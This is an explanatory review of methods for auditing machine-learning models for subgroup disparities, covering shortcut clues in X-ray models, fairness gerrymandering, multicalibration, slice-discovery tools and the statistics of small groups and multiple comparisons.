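They took the idea from a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data hadn't helped, and neither had altering the parts of the images that differ between the sexes. Other researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model had been using as signs of disease. When they balanced the test images for these objects, the model's performance no longer differed between the sexes.

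Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets of digits, X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was a pacemaker. The team selected training images so that having a pacemaker matched having the disease in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. An ordinary model's accuracy was 90% on data like its training set, but fell to 66% on images in which pacemakers and disease were unrelated.

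Next they tried four established methods for reducing bias, giving each method different groups. The table shows average results across the four datasets for the two methods that change how much weight each group gets in training. Accuracy and gaps are for the groups that originally showed the disparity, such as men and women.

| Groups used for the repair | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap |
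|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups with the disparity (such as sex) | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Clue and label (such as pacemaker and disease) | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Clue, label and the groups with the disparity | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The slight decline in the second row is within the variation between runs, so this table alone shows only that grouping by sex didn't help. But in 10 of 16 experiments across all the methods, using such groups also lowered performance on the whole test set.

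Counting the images explains most of this. In 1,000 training X-rays, half from each sex, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 475 images of one sex and 400 of the other. Balancing the sexes changes nothing because they are already balanced, and the pacemaker still predicts the diagnosis correctly in 875 images. Giving equal weight to all four combinations of pacemaker and disease makes the pacemaker useless as a clue, because it is then right only half the time. Weighting by sex as well helps a little more, since 100 of the 125 images that contradict the clue come from the same sex.

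The two weighting methods gave worse results once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but they still did better than ordinary training. These labeling errors were random, however, and errors in inferred race tend to correlate with neighborhood and name.

In the tax study, too, comparing taxpayers by race revealed the disparity, but the remedy in the simulations was to change what the software looked for, which did not require knowing anyone's race. Alloula and colleagues likewise recommend that auditors keep measuring gaps between the groups they care about, and choose the groups for a repair based on what caused the gap.

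Finding the cause is the hard part. The team knew that pacemakers caused the errors because it had set up the experiment that way, and it studied only misleading clues, not other sources of bias such as too little data on a group. A hospital that has recorded only its patients' sex would have no pacemaker labels. Alloula and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to attempt a repair until someone has investigated the errors. Until then, the errors would continue for the patients for whom the model works poorly, unless the hospital also limits how doctors use it.

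## Automated searches for failing subgroups

A few attributes can combine into thousands of subgroups, and most auditors check only a handful. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for subgroups on which a model performs badly. In a table, these programs search through combinations of columns. Photographs and text have no columns, so the programs group similar items that the model gets wrong. Somebody still has to check whether the model really fails on the group that each result seems to describe.

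### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example of why checking one attribute at a time is not enough. Half of a population is Black and half is white, each half contains as many men as women, and a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. The acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
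| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares the races and then the sexes finds perfect demographic parity. If the true outcomes are unrelated to race and sex, the error rates match too.

To measure such a problem, Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by its size:

violation = (subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's rate − overall rate|

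A group's violation is its share of the data multiplied by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. For Black women, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. When the rate is the false positive rate, the share counts only group members whose true outcome is negative. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, Black defendants with no new arrest made up 29% of all defendants, and their false positive rate was 9.7 points above the overall rate, so the violation was 0.028. The violation for white defendants was also 0.028, because a group and everyone outside it always have the same value.

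The weighting keeps tiny groups with unreliable rates from dominating the search, but it also limits how large a violation they can show. A group that makes up 1% of the population can never reach a violation of 0.01, however badly the classifier treats it. A 50-point gap for that group counts the same as a 2-point gap for a quarter of the population. An auditor worried about a particular small group should look at the unweighted gap.

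The search must also limit what counts as a group. If any set of people counted, the people a classifier misclassifies would form a group with a 100% error rate, and every imperfect classifier would fail the audit. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by a fairly simple rule on the protected attributes, such as a combination of values or a weighted sum above a cutoff.

### Auditing by predicting decisions

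Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion combinations. The data an auditor needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, according to Kearns and colleagues, but checking the combinations one by one takes far too long.

They show that an auditor can instead try to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example above, race predicts the decision no better than a coin toss, and neither does sex. But a rule that predicts "accepted" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. When a classifier accepts half of all people, the best use of a subgroup as a predictor has a simple relationship to its violation:

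accuracy = 0.5 + 2 × violation

The subgroup with the largest violation is then the one whose membership best predicts the decisions. To audit false positives, the auditor repeats this with only the people whose true outcome is negative. Neither audit requires the classifier's other inputs, such as purchased consumer data.

Auditing for failing subgroups is linked to agnostic learning, the task of finding the best rule of a given type when no rule fits perfectly. Agnostic learning is computationally hard even for simple combinations of attributes, so under standard assumptions no fast method can solve every such audit. This limit concerns the worst case. Ordinary regression often predicts well on real data, and when it does, it can serve as an auditor. Any violation it finds is present in the data, but it may miss others.

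A follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tested whether gerrymandering arises when nobody intends it. It used four datasets of 396 to 2,053 records, covering crime in US communities, law students, school students and incomes. On three of them, equalizing false positive rates one attribute at a time left much larger subgroup violations than using an algorithm that targeted subgroups directly. On the law school data, the simpler approach did nearly as well.

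In the crime data, the subgroup algorithm reduced the largest violation the auditor could find from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the classifier's error rate rose from 12% to 16%. A violation of 0.026 could mean a 26-point gap for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Whether the reduction justifies four more errors per hundred communities depends on what the predictions are for.

Because the regression-based auditor could have missed violations, the team also exhaustively checked 400 groups defined by two attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. Before correction, 61% of these groups had a violation above 0.02. The classifier wrongly labeled communities as violent more often where many residents were white and few were Black. After about 1,300 rounds of correction, every group's violation was below 0.0028. This is reassuring, but the check covered only two of the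 dataset's 18 protected attributes. The team also took all measurements on the training data, so the improvement could be smaller for new cases.

### Multicalibration

A lender can give everyone in a group a score of 0.6 and remain calibrated, even if half of them have a 90% chance of repaying. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter requirement called multicalibration. Scores must be approximately calibrated in every one of a large collection of possibly overlapping subgroups. If applicants' incomes identify the reliable half, that subgroup has a score of 0.6 but a repayment rate of 90%, so the lender fails the test. The subgroups can be defined by any recorded feature, even one unrelated to a protected attribute.

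Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to subgroups that someone could have identified from the data in advance. They give the example of a forecaster who, on each of ten days, predicts an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were well calibrated. On the days that turned out sunny, the forecast chance of rain was much higher in the first city than in the second, but nobody could have known beforehand which days those would be. For the same reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue, different error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. Their argument supports Northpointe's side of the COMPAS dispute, although they require much more than calibration by race.

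To achieve multicalibration, a program looks for a subgroup and a range of scores where the average outcome differs from the average score. It shifts those scores, then looks for the next violation. In theory, this need not reduce accuracy, because each correction moves the scores closer to the true probabilities. In the worst case, the search for violations is as hard as agnostic learning, as is the audit for gerrymandering.

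Because real datasets are finite, a correction can overfit them. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They found that ordinary training often produces nearly multicalibrated scores. For simple neural networks on tabular data, post-processing did not improve calibration in the worst-off group. It could help models that were initially poorly calibrated, as well as large image and language models, but the results depended heavily on the settings. Standard calibration methods that ignore groups sometimes did almost as well and required far less computation.

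These results are encouraging for the groups that people usually name. Hansen and colleagues checked 10 to 20 subgroups per dataset, such as seniors or Black women, so the results are weaker evidence about the many combinations that nobody lists.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta that does not need a list of groups. The user names the features that matter, such as age and country. The method trains decision trees on those features and the model's own score to find regions where the score is too high or too low. Correcting one region can introduce errors in another, so the method repeats the process until results on held-out data stop improving. If the first round makes those results worse, the method leaves the original model unchanged.

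Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live comparisons on 27 of them, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it reduced overall calibration error in 86.0% and log loss, a penalty for confident wrong scores, in 88.7%. This is strong evidence that companies can use multicalibration at scale without making their models worse. But these overall measures don't show how much any disadvantaged group gained. Auditors would also usually want a list of the groups the model had been failing, and MCGrad outputs only a corrected model.

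### Slice Finder

Engineers who want such a list call the subgroups slices. Slice Finder, from Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches a table for slices that are large, easy to describe and worse than the rest of the data. It measures how much worse with an effect size:

effect size = (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √[(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere) / 2]

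The loss can be any measure of error for one case, such as log loss. An effect size of 1 means that the averages are about one standard deviation apart, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The search has four steps:

1. List every slice with one condition, such as "sex = male".
2. Keep those whose effect size reaches a threshold chosen by the user. Starting with the largest slice, test whether chance could explain the difference, with a correction for the number of tests.
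3. Report the slices that pass. Add a second condition to each of the others, and repeat.
4. Stop after finding as many slices as the user asked for.

Slice Finder does not subdivide a slice it has already reported. This keeps the results short, but Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that it can hide the slices with the largest errors. For example, if the program reports a mild problem among men, it will not report a severe problem among men over 60.

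Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data into parts that don't overlap and so can miss one of two overlapping slices. To compare the methods, they planted bad slices by flipping labels at random in parts of the data. The step-by-step search recovered these slices more accurately than the tree did, and both did much better than grouping similar records. The test somewhat favored the step-by-step search, because each planted slice in the artificial dataset was defined by one or two values, the form that search looks for.

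Two groups with different base rates can have the same true and false positive rates but different accuracy. A classifier with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups satisfies equalized odds, but its accuracy is 75% in a group with a base rate of 50% and 87% in a group with a base rate of 10%. The Slice Finder paper suggests using the tool to look for violations of equalized odds, wrongly assuming that a gap in accuracy implies a gap in true or false positive rates. An auditor who cares about a particular error rate should search on that rate directly.

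### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm's program ranks slices by a single score that rewards high error and penalizes small size:

score = α × (average error in slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases / cases in slice − 1)

The user chooses the weight α, and only slices with a score above zero qualify. The published algorithm lists 0.5 as the default, but no slice can qualify at that value, because it would have to contain more than all of the errors in the dataset. At 0.95, a slice with half of the cases needs an error rate just over 1.05 times the average. A slice with 5% of the cases needs more than twice the average, and one with 1% needs more than six times.

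The group a search finds can depend on the weight. Chung and colleagues report results for a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its overall log loss was 0.35 for about 30,000 people. The last two columns apply the SliceLine formula to their rounded figures.

| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
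| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Professional occupation | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 | −0.51 | 0.22 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 | −3.13 | −0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.3, Slice Finder would report only people with doctorates from this list, provided they passed its significance test. SliceLine would leave them out at either weight. Neither program is wrong. Slice Finder looks for a large difference, while SliceLine looks for a difference that affects many people. Someone auditing for harm to minorities should be wary of any score that penalizes small groups, and should say which weight produced the results. (A high loss might also only mean that the incomes of people with doctorates are harder to predict.)

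SliceLine's advantage is that it always finds the highest-scoring slices. It can do this without checking every combination because adding a condition never increases a slice's size or total error. The program uses the sizes and total errors of broader slices to calculate the highest score a narrower slice could have. If that score is below zero or below the scores of the best slices found so far, it drops the narrower slice and any slice made by adding conditions to it. It also drops slices under a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 cases, whichever is larger. If only 250 of the 30,000 people in the census data had a certain occupation, SliceLine would not need to check any combination that included it.

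Sagadeeva and Boehm report that this makes a complete search feasible on several real datasets, including some too large for one computer's memory. Their finding does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns the worst case. The guarantee covers only slices that are defined by combinations of recorded values and are above the minimum size.

SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm think false discoveries are unlikely because the program returns a few large slices that a person then inspects. That seems optimistic, because the worst of thousands of slices will usually look worse than it is, and a person inspecting the same data cannot tell by how much.

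### DivExplorer and SubROC

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer, a tool that lists every combination of values that is common enough in the data, with less emphasis on selecting a few subgroups. It uses methods developed for finding items that shoppers often buy together. For each combination, it computes the divergence, which is the difference between a rate in that subgroup and the same rate overall.

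It then estimates how much each attribute value contributes, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Suppose that a model's false positive rate is 10% overall, 13% for men, 18% for people under 25 and 22% for men under 25. The last group's divergence is 12 points. Being male adds 3 points on its own and 4 among people under 25, for an average of 3.5. Being under 25 adds 8 points on its own and 9 among men, for an average of 8.5. Age therefore accounts for most of the 12-point divergence, but this doesn't show that age causes the errors.

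A complete list contains many near-duplicates. The software's page on PyPI, a public collection of Python packages, describes an option that removes a subgroup if a broader one has almost the same divergence. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would remove "men under 25" in this example, because "under 25" is only 4 points lower. Unlike Slice Finder, this option would keep the narrower group if its problem were much worse.

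Some models are used mainly to rank people, for example to decide which patients a nurse should call first. AUC measures how well a model ranks by comparing pairs of cases, so an auditor can't calculate it with SliceLine's method of averaging one error per person. *SubROC* (2025) adapts the search to AUC and similar measures. It can find subgroups in which a model ranks people in the wrong order, even when the subgroups' error rates at one threshold look normal.

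### Domino, for images and other unlabeled data

All of these tools depend on recorded columns. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a chest drain, no combination of columns will reveal that a model fails on patients without one. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) looks for such unrecorded subgroups in three steps.

It first converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a model trained on pictures and their captions. The model also converts phrases, so a picture of a snowy road and the words "snowy road" get similar numbers.

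Next, Domino sorts the images into clusters whose members have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. One cluster might contain pictures of empty sky that a bird detector labeled as birds. A setting controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to image content.

Finally, it describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the most common class, which leaves whatever sets the cluster apart. It then picks the closest match from thousands of candidate phrases.

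To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with a known bad slice, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the models were real, and others were simulated to make errors at random outside the planted slice, so that Domino would not be penalized for finding another true problem. The table shows how the team created the slices and, for the photographs, how often Domino gave the slice's correct name or a synonym.

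| Kind of slice | How the team created it | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass made up 1% to 10% of its class | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | The label was correlated with another feature | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 1% to 30% of a subclass's labels were wrong | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Across all 1,235 cases, Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. That is impressive given that it had to pick the right phrase out of thousands, but it missed almost two-thirds of the slices, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a model has no failing subgroups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give users a false sense of security. They also point out that its embeddings come from image and text pairs on the web, so it may be worse at detecting groups that are poorly represented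 there.

For rare and noisy slices in photographs, an average of 6.4 of Domino's ten top-ranked images in a slice belonged to the planted one, about twice as many as with the next-best method. For correlation slices, though, Domino did worse than a baseline that sorted the images into the four cells of the confusion matrix. This is probably because a model that treats sky as a sign of birds makes most of its false positives on images of sky without birds, so the false-positive cell closely matches the slice. An auditor who suspects a shortcut should look through the false positives and false negatives before trying a more elaborate method.

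### What people conclude from a slice

Domino's benchmark measured whether a slice matched a planted group. In practice, nobody knows in advance which group the model fails on, and a person has to look at a set of pictures and work out what is wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right.

They trained a model to detect objects in photographs from COCO, and used its natural errors instead of planting any. They produced 60 slices of photographs showing airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Domino and a similar tool called PlaneSpot made 20 each, and the other 20 were random samples of pictures in which the model had missed the object. Fifteen students with experience in machine learning each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at up to 20 pictures and described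 a group on which the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

To check each description, the team then looked for up to 40 pictures of the same object that fitted it, including ones the model had gotten right. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

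| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 pictures that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Domino clearly beat random errors, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could easily be due to chance. Even random errors led to a correct description about a third of the time, so studies without this baseline will make a tool look more useful than it is.

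Students found the slices from both tools easier to describe than the random errors. But among the tools' slices, the number of pictures that fitted a description had practically no relationship to whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of the descriptions were right, compared with 61% for all of the tools' slices. Researchers had often counted a slice as a success if it was easy to describe, and this result undermines that practice. The three students who looked at each slice also often disagreed. All three described the same group for only 25% of the tools' slices, and they gave three different answers for 30%.

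This was a small study in which students looked at pictures of everyday objects. Experts might do better with X-rays they know well, or worse if the relevant feature is subtle. The test also made the descriptions look slightly more accurate than they were, because the pictures used for checking came from the same pool the tools had searched and could include some of the errors that prompted a description.

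### Why a convincing slice can be wrong

Johnson and colleagues think that the tools mislead people because the tools search for errors. Suppose that a model misses 10% of stop signs in every kind of weather, including 20 of the 200 photographed in snow. A tool that groups similar-looking errors may put those 20 pictures in one slice. A user who sees a slice made up entirely of failures in snow will naturally conclude that the model can't handle snow. But the model recognized the sign in the other 180 snowy photographs. Its error rate in snow is the same as anywhere else, so a company that collected more snowy pictures would be wasting its money.

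A slice from a table includes everyone who fits its description. "Education = doctorate" covers everyone with a doctorate, whether the model was right or wrong about them, so the error rate does belong to that group, though it may still be off by chance. An image slice has no such fixed membership. It can contain the model's failures on a group and leave out its successes. The group a person names is then much larger than the slice and may not have a high error rate. Kearns and colleagues avoided a similar problem by refusing to count a classifier's mistakes as a group.

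Making slices more coherent will not necessarily prevent false conclusions. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes measuring coherence by how closely a slice's members lie together in the data, and searches for slices that are both coherent and high in error. Such slices should be easier to describe, but the 20 snowy photographs are already perfectly coherent and still lead to a false conclusion.

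The remedy is to treat a slice as a hypothesis and test it on the whole group, including the cases the model got right. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced a chest X-ray model's performance gap between men and women to drains and ECG wires. The slices only suggested that the model was relying on these objects, and the study tested the idea by balancing the images for them, which gave far better evidence than the slices alone.

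SemSlicer, a 2024 tool, tests a user's hypothesis about where a model fails. The user describes a group in words, and a language model labels which items in the dataset belong to it. Because it labels items the audited model got right as well as those it got wrong, the error rate applies to the whole group, as long as the labels are accurate. SemSlicer can check a suspicion about snow, for example, but the user has to think of that group first.

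## Small samples and many comparisons

A slice that looks bad after a search may owe its error rate to chance, and so may a group that an auditor chose in advance. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of cases wrong in every group, and an auditor tests it on 50 people from each. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n] = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 4.2 percentage points

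Here p is the true error rate and n is the number of people. A rough 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors in each direction, so a group with a measured rate of 10% has an interval from about 2% to 18%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.)

With ten such groups, the lowest and highest measured error rates will average roughly 4% and 17%, a gap of about 13 percentage points. A reader would probably conclude that the classifier's error rate is four times as high for one group as for another, although its true error rate is the same for all ten.

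### How splitting the data creates gaps

Finer groups make the problem worse. The table shows what happens to 5,000 people when the true error rate is 10% for everyone.

| Number of groups | People in each | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 500 | 4 points |
| 50 | 100 | 13 points |
| 100 | 50 | 21 points |

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) took a model that predicts patients' deaths and tested it on 30 groups, each a combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had between 9 and 817 patients, with a median of only five deaths. The model's true positive rate ranged from 33% to 100%, but chance alone could produce much of that range. If the true rate were 70% everywhere and every group had five deaths, about five of the 30 groups would score 100% and about five others would score 40% or less. The paper acknowledges that small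 groups partly explain the extremes. It also found differences among groups with more deaths, which are better evidence.

The simple formula for the standard error breaks down in very small groups. If a classifier makes no mistakes on eight people, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the error rate were known exactly. Yet a classifier with a true error rate of 31% would get all eight right about one time in twenty. Wilson's interval, a common alternative, runs from 0% to 32% here. The usual interval for AUC also performs very poorly in small groups, so *meval* (2025), a toolbox for subgroup analysis, switches to a different one for groups of 50 or fewer.

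### Why gap measures are biased upward

Fairlearn's default difference subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, so it tends to select one group whose measured rate is too high by chance and one whose rate is too low. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures of disparity among groups, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the variance. In simulations of 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, every measure overstated the true differences on average. An auditor could therefore find more disparity by language than by age merely because the data contains more languages than age bands.

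The variance is the easiest measure to correct, because the size of its bias follows from the standard errors:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The auditor subtracts the last term and reports zero if the result is negative. In the example with groups of 50, the measured variance averages 18 squared percentage points and the squared standard error is also 18, so the difference is zero.

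Putting an interval around the corrected variance takes a second correction. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. But the data already contains noise, and each new sample adds about as much again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the original amount from each bootstrap result. They tested this on 100 simulated groups, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance:

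| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true rate, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true rate, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different true rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from US census records and compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, normally strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The oldest of the eight age groups made up about 0.1% of the test data, roughly 15 people, and only those with high incomes counted toward the true positive rate.

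A corrected variance doesn't identify the worst-off group, and it is in squared percentage points, which few readers find intuitive. An auditor who prefers to report the largest gap can simulate the audit with the same true rate for every group, as in the first table, and report the measured gap alongside the one that chance alone would produce.

### When a test is too weak to find a gap

Small samples also hide real disparities. Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. Suppose the true error rates of two groups are 10% and 20%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is:

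n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With only 50 people in each group, the power is about 29%, so the auditor would miss a doubled error rate about seven times in ten. Detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 10% would take about 680 people per group. If the measure is the true positive rate for a disease that affects one person in ten, finding 196 actual positives requires testing nearly 2,000 people from each group.

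Many studies fall short of this. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) looks at studies of models that predict student performance. Their test sets rarely exceed 2,000 people, and minority groups make up a small share. The paper suggests that low power may explain why some of these studies find bias and others don't, and that researchers may have to pool data from several institutions.

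Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that when a classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, the smallest group its test can find at a disadvantage has 35 members, all of them rejected. If a group faces the same 90% rejection rate as everyone else, the chance that all its members are rejected is 12% for a group of 20 and 2.5% for a group of 35.

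Ferrara and colleagues also show the problems with flagging every gap above 10 points regardless of group size. They split the COMPAS data and a set of census records at random 20 times, and retrained and audited a model each time. The fixed cutoff flagged small groups whose intervals included zero, and for one of them the verdict changed in about half the splits. It also passed at least one large group with a small but statistically clear gap. Their own test handles both cases, but it treats any gap distinguishable from zero as a violation, which in a group of a million people could be a gap of a tenth of a point.

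It is better to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and compare the whole interval with that tolerance. If the interval is entirely above the tolerance, the audit has found a problem. If it is entirely below, the auditor can reasonably say that the groups fare about the same. If it includes the tolerance, the result is inconclusive. For example, with 50 people in each of two groups and a measured error rate of 10% in both, the interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +12 points. The audit can't rule out a 10-point gap, even though it measured none.

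*Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested this advice by repeating audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic, which should not affect a fairness verdict. Of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. The exact proportions mean little because this comparison was made after the results were known and many of the verdicts share the same records.

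### Testing many groups

Auditors often summarize a test with a p-value, the probability of measuring a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no true gap. If they test one group with no true gap and flag p-values below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is a tolerable 5%. With 20 independent tests and no true gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

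The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, so each of the 20 groups would need a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5%, but it costs a lot of power. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of flags that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroup audits in three steps:

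1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position k a limit of (k / number of groups) × the share of false flags the auditor will accept. Find the last p-value that is within its limit.
3. Flag that group and every group before it.

Here is an invented audit of ten groups, in which the auditor accepts 10% false flags:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
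|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.24 or more | 0.07 to 0.10 | No | No |

The second group's p-value exceeds its own limit, but the procedure flags the group because a later group's p-value is within its limit. Flagging every group with a p-value below 0.10 would have produced six flags, and a Bonferroni correction at the same level would have produced only one.

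The 10% is an average over many audits, so a particular audit can do worse. If no group truly differs, every flag is false, and the procedure then limits the chance of raising even one flag, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out. The standard guarantee also assumes the tests are independent or related in certain favorable ways. Overlapping groups, such as women and women over 60, may not meet this condition. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works for any overlap but has stricter limits, and in the example it would flag only the first group.

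### Why groups found by search need fresh data

A search program may examine thousands of groups and report only one. If it examines 1,000 separate groups of 50 people, each with a true error rate of 10%, the worst group will have a measured error rate of about 26% on average. A test that treats this group as if the auditor had chosen it in advance would give a p-value of about 0.001. But the expected error rate in 50 new people from that group is still 10%.

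Medical researchers face the same problem when they search trial data for the patients who benefited most. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) treats finding a subgroup and reporting its result as separate statistical problems, because the search picked the subgroup for its extreme result.

The simplest remedy is to search one part of the data and test the findings on another. *SubROC* does this by comparing each slice it finds with 1,000 random sets, drawn from the second part, that have the same size and mix of outcomes. It then applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. Splitting the data makes each part smaller, which hurts small groups most. *Chiseling* (2025) proposes a way to waste less data. It starts with everyone and gradually shrinks the group, using only data from people already cut to decide what to cut next. Nobody still in the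 group has influenced its boundaries, so their results remain a fair test.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Another approach is to calculate bounds for a whole collection of groups, wide enough that all of them are likely to be correct together. An auditor can then single out any group in the collection, even after seeing the results. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap:

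1. Draw a new sample from the data and calculate every group's gap.
2. Measure how far each gap has moved from its original value, scaled for the group's size, and keep only the largest movement.
3. Repeat many times, and find the value that this largest movement stays below in 95% of the samples.
4. Use that value to set the margin for every group, converting it back to suit the group's size.

The bounds hold for all groups together because the margin allows for the largest movement in any group. Without the scaling, the erratic results of the smallest groups would make the margin very wide for every group. Even with it, groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, get loose bounds.

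Cherian and Candès tried this on 4,000 artificial cases with a model that predicts ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 overlapping slices of the data and found, with 95% confidence, that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every slice covering a fifth of the scale. This is useful because it rules out, at that confidence level, a badly failing slice of that size anywhere in the collection. However, the guarantee is for large samples and doesn't cover slices outside the collection.

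They use a looser standard for flagging groups than for certifying them, reasoning that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one as fair. They audited COMPAS on 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, and tested which had a false positive rate more than 5 points above average, while limiting the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. The 5-point threshold suits a court better than a test for any difference, because some difference is almost certain among 58 groups.

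### Borrowing strength across groups

All of these methods evaluate a group using only data from its own members, so they reveal little about a group of six people. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. The sample included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients. Auditors usually drop such groups or merge them into "other".

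Statisticians can instead use what the other groups reveal. The basic idea is shrinkage, which pulls each group's measured rate toward the overall rate:

estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + squared standard error)

Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one group has a measured rate of 20%. If the group has 50 members, w is 9 / (9 + 18), or one third, and the estimate is 13.3%. With 500 members, w is 0.83 and the estimate is 18.3%. Estimates for unusual groups are biased toward the overall rate, but across all groups the estimates are closer to the truth on average than the measured rates because chance affects them less.

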